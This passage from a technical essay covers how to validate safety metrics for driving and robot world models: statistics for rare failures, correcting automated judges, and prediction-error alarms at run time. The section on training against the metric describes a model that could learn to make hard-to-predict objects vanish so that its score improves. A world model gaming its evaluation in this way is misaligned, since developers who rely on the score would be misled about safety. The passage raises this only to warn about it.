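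The comparison needs several planners because the same error can be harmless to one and dangerous to another. Suppose a pedestrian is 12 metres away and the model predicts 15. A planner that brakes below 10 metres would not brake at either distance, but one that brakes below 14 metres fails to brake because of the error. A metric that correlates with collisions for only one of these planners may reflect that planner's braking rule more than the quality of the predictions.

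Some hazards should be kept out of the metric's design and used later to test what it misses. The designers might work with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, while a separate team prepares tests with a loose dog, a fallen ladder and a patch of ice. If deleting the ladder from the world model's predictions causes crashes but doesn't change the score, the metric covers only the hazards on its list. Once the designers fix that omission, the ladder is no longer a fair test, and the other team needs a new hazard.

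### Rare harms and small comparisons

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the trials leave plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Running the same ten scenes 3,000 times each wouldn't be enough, because the results would provide little evidence about other scenes.

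For a measured share $\hat p$, such as collision recall, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range of

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Vista predicted 9 of 100 collisions half a second before impact, so its true recall could be from about 5% to 16%. GEM predicted 12 of the same 100. Even if those 12 included all of Vista's 9, the difference of three scenes could easily be due to chance.

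Correlations across a few systems are also very uncertain. An approximate 95% range for a correlation $r$ across $n$ systems is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

The correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's composite and driving in Bench2Drive is based on eight systems, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.53 to 0.98. Wang and colleagues, who made the comparison, note that the same system's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and most of the published scores come from single runs. The plain sum of the drivable-area and progress components also gives a correlation of 0.90, so eight systems are too few to show which formula is best.

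A few similar systems can also produce most of a correlation. Across eight video models, Jain and Wu found that higher SSIM went with larger errors in 3D position, with a correlation of 0.89 and a range of 0.43 to 0.99. Two of the eight are versions of the same model, Seedance 2.0, and have by far the lowest SSIM and the smallest position errors. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.49, which is compatible with no relationship when only six models remain. The full result is still good evidence that choosing a model by SSIM can lead to the wrong choice, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

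A component of the metric can't reliably rank systems that all score near its maximum. All eight systems in the NAVSIM comparison scored at least 99.9 out of 100 for comfort. If one system fails in 1 of 1,000 scenes and another in 2, a different result in a single scene can erase the difference. The component can still serve as a minimum standard, because a system that scored 90 would stand out. Ranking good systems requires harder scenes or many more scenes.

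### Checking the judge

Many safety metrics depend on a person, a detector or a vision-language model to decide what a generated video shows. Suppose an automated judge recognizes 90% of collisions but also reports a collision in 5% of videos that don't contain one. If a world model shows a collision in 9% of scenes, the judge will report 12.7%. If another model shows a collision in 86% of scenes, the judge will report 78.1%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the two models from 77 points to about 65.

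If $s$ is the share of collisions the judge recognizes and $f$ is its false alarm rate, a developer can recover the true share from the reported share $m$:

$$\frac{m - f}{s - f}.$$

This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model. The rates differed in MiraBench, where the judge flagged only a third of the biased videos from one model, Happy Horse. Developers should therefore report the judge's agreement with people for each model and each kind of failure, as well as overall.

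Raw agreement can also be misleading when harm is rare. If 5% of videos show a collision, a judge that never reports one agrees with people 95% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, while the judge that never reports a collision scores slightly below 0. Under the *WeVisCut* protocol, a metric that depends on automated judgements can't support a claim by itself if alpha is below 0.6. A safety metric may need a higher minimum, especially if most disagreements are about collisions.

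Human reviewers also make mistakes. In its description of the labelling, the neutral world model study gives no figure for how often its reviewers agreed, so it is hard to tell how many borderline contacts they could have labelled differently.

Detectors need a similar check on real frames. If a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in real video, some of the pedestrians it fails to find in generated video may be there. Planting a fault directly in the video tests the detector and the formula together. Jain and Wu's test of 3D position seems to have changed the recorded positions instead. That tests the formula but not the network that estimates depth from the picture.

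### When developers train against the metric

A metric that predicts harm well today may stop doing so once developers optimize for it. Wang and colleagues warn that systems could "game" an imperfect offline score without driving better. For example, a model trained to lower its error on the *RigidBench* measurement that skips vanished objects could learn to make an object disappear whenever its path became hard to predict.

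Using a metric to choose among saved versions of a model is a milder form of training against it. Jain and Wu trained the video model Wan 2.2 on 5,000 simulated videos and tested six versions saved during full training. The best version reduced the error in 3D position from 2.64 to 2.11, or 20%, while SSIM hardly changed. But they chose that version using the same 100 examples on which they report the result. The versions saved just before and after it scored 2.21 and 2.20, so about 17% is probably a fairer estimate. A developer who looked only at position would also have missed that the measure of whether objects keep their identity got slightly worse.

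Developers should repeat the checks after training. Planted faults can show whether the metric still responds to known errors, but they won't reveal new ways the model has learned to exploit the metric. Finding those requires fresh scenes, people watching the videos whose scores improved most, and a closed-loop test that nobody has used for training or for choosing a model version. If the score keeps improving but simulated collisions do not decrease, developers should change the metric.

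### Prediction error as a warning during operation

A robot can compare its world model's predictions with what its sensors then record, and stop or replan if the difference is large. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tested this with DreamerV3. At each step the model predicted the next 16 steps, and the system calculated the average error once those steps had passed. When they hit a small flying quadcopter with a broomstick, the error peaked clearly and then returned to normal. They suggest using such a peak to trigger an emergency stop.

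Setting the threshold is difficult. In one simulation, a fault in a robot arm's elbow raised the error from about 0.4 to 1.0. But before the fault, the error had reached about 1.5 while the arm was picking up a ball. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have stopped the arm during normal work.

Hristov and colleagues found a similar problem in simulated videos of a ball above either a solid platform or an opening. The ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Stopping produced a higher average error in both settings, even though it is physically impossible only above the opening. An error threshold set on separate scenes flagged about 69% of the possible events as impossible. Its accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The error evidently depended more on the type of motion than on whether the motion was possible.

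Other systems use more specific warnings:

- *EMPIRIC* (2026) states the expected result of each robot skill, such as two glued blocks rising together. If the result is more likely false than true, the robot stops the sequence and returns control for replanning.
- *EWAM* (2026) corrects the robot's actions and returns to a recent stable state when the prediction error exceeds a moving threshold. Collisions and empty grasps also trigger a correction, whatever the prediction error.
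- *OA-WAM* (2026) compares the predicted and detected positions of each object, and searches for the objects again if one is too far from its prediction.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, by Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, instead uses surprise to identify bad sensor data. With several sensors, the system ignores those that make the new observation most surprising to the world model. With one camera, it rejects frames whose reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal and continues from the model's own prediction. In a simulated four-lane driving task, this method scored best under every type of image corruption tested. When the input to the video model Cosmos was corrupted, rejecting bad frames raised a general video-quality score from 0.755 to 0.810.

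Ignoring the camera when reconstruction error is large is useful if the lens is dirty, but it could be dangerous if the error comes from a real event. A pedestrian who suddenly fills the view may produce a large error, and ignoring the camera would then remove the evidence that the car needs to brake. The tests with several sensors also always left at least one sensor working. Slowing down while rejecting frames would be safer than driving on as usual.

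Small hazards may not trigger an alarm. In the street example, suppose the model's squared error is normally 0.0005 with a standard deviation of 0.0002. If a pedestrian appears where the model predicted an empty road, the error over the whole frame rises to about 0.00105. That is less than three standard deviations above normal, so it would not reach a five-standard-deviation threshold. Over the pedestrian's own pixels, the error is 0.25, about 500 times the normal level. Tracking each object separately can catch this local error, provided the system detects the pedestrian.

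The training data also affect what counts as surprising. In *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023) show a world model's reconstruction of a street that leaves out a cyclist, and propose using such failures to detect unusual events. They warn that this method may miss an unusual event that was already in the training data. Adding accident videos to the training data could therefore make accidents harder to detect this way, even as it helps the model predict crashes.

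Some warnings can come before the robot acts. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) trained a second network to recognize familiar states, and penalized plans whose predicted states it reconstructed poorly. In simulated tasks with loose grains, rope and cloth, the final arrangement's distance from the goal fell by 7%, 27% and 42%, respectively. These are averages over only five scenes per task, using the best of several penalty weights, and another weight made the result for grains worse. The method also steers the robot away from unfamiliar states that may be safe.

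Neither kind of warning reliably catches a confident mistake in a familiar scene. If the model predicts that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb, the predicted state looks ordinary and there is no error to measure until the pedestrian steps out. If the error is averaged over 16 steps at ten steps per second, the average then takes 1.6 seconds to reach its full size. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 22 metres in that time, more than the 14 metres it needs to stop.
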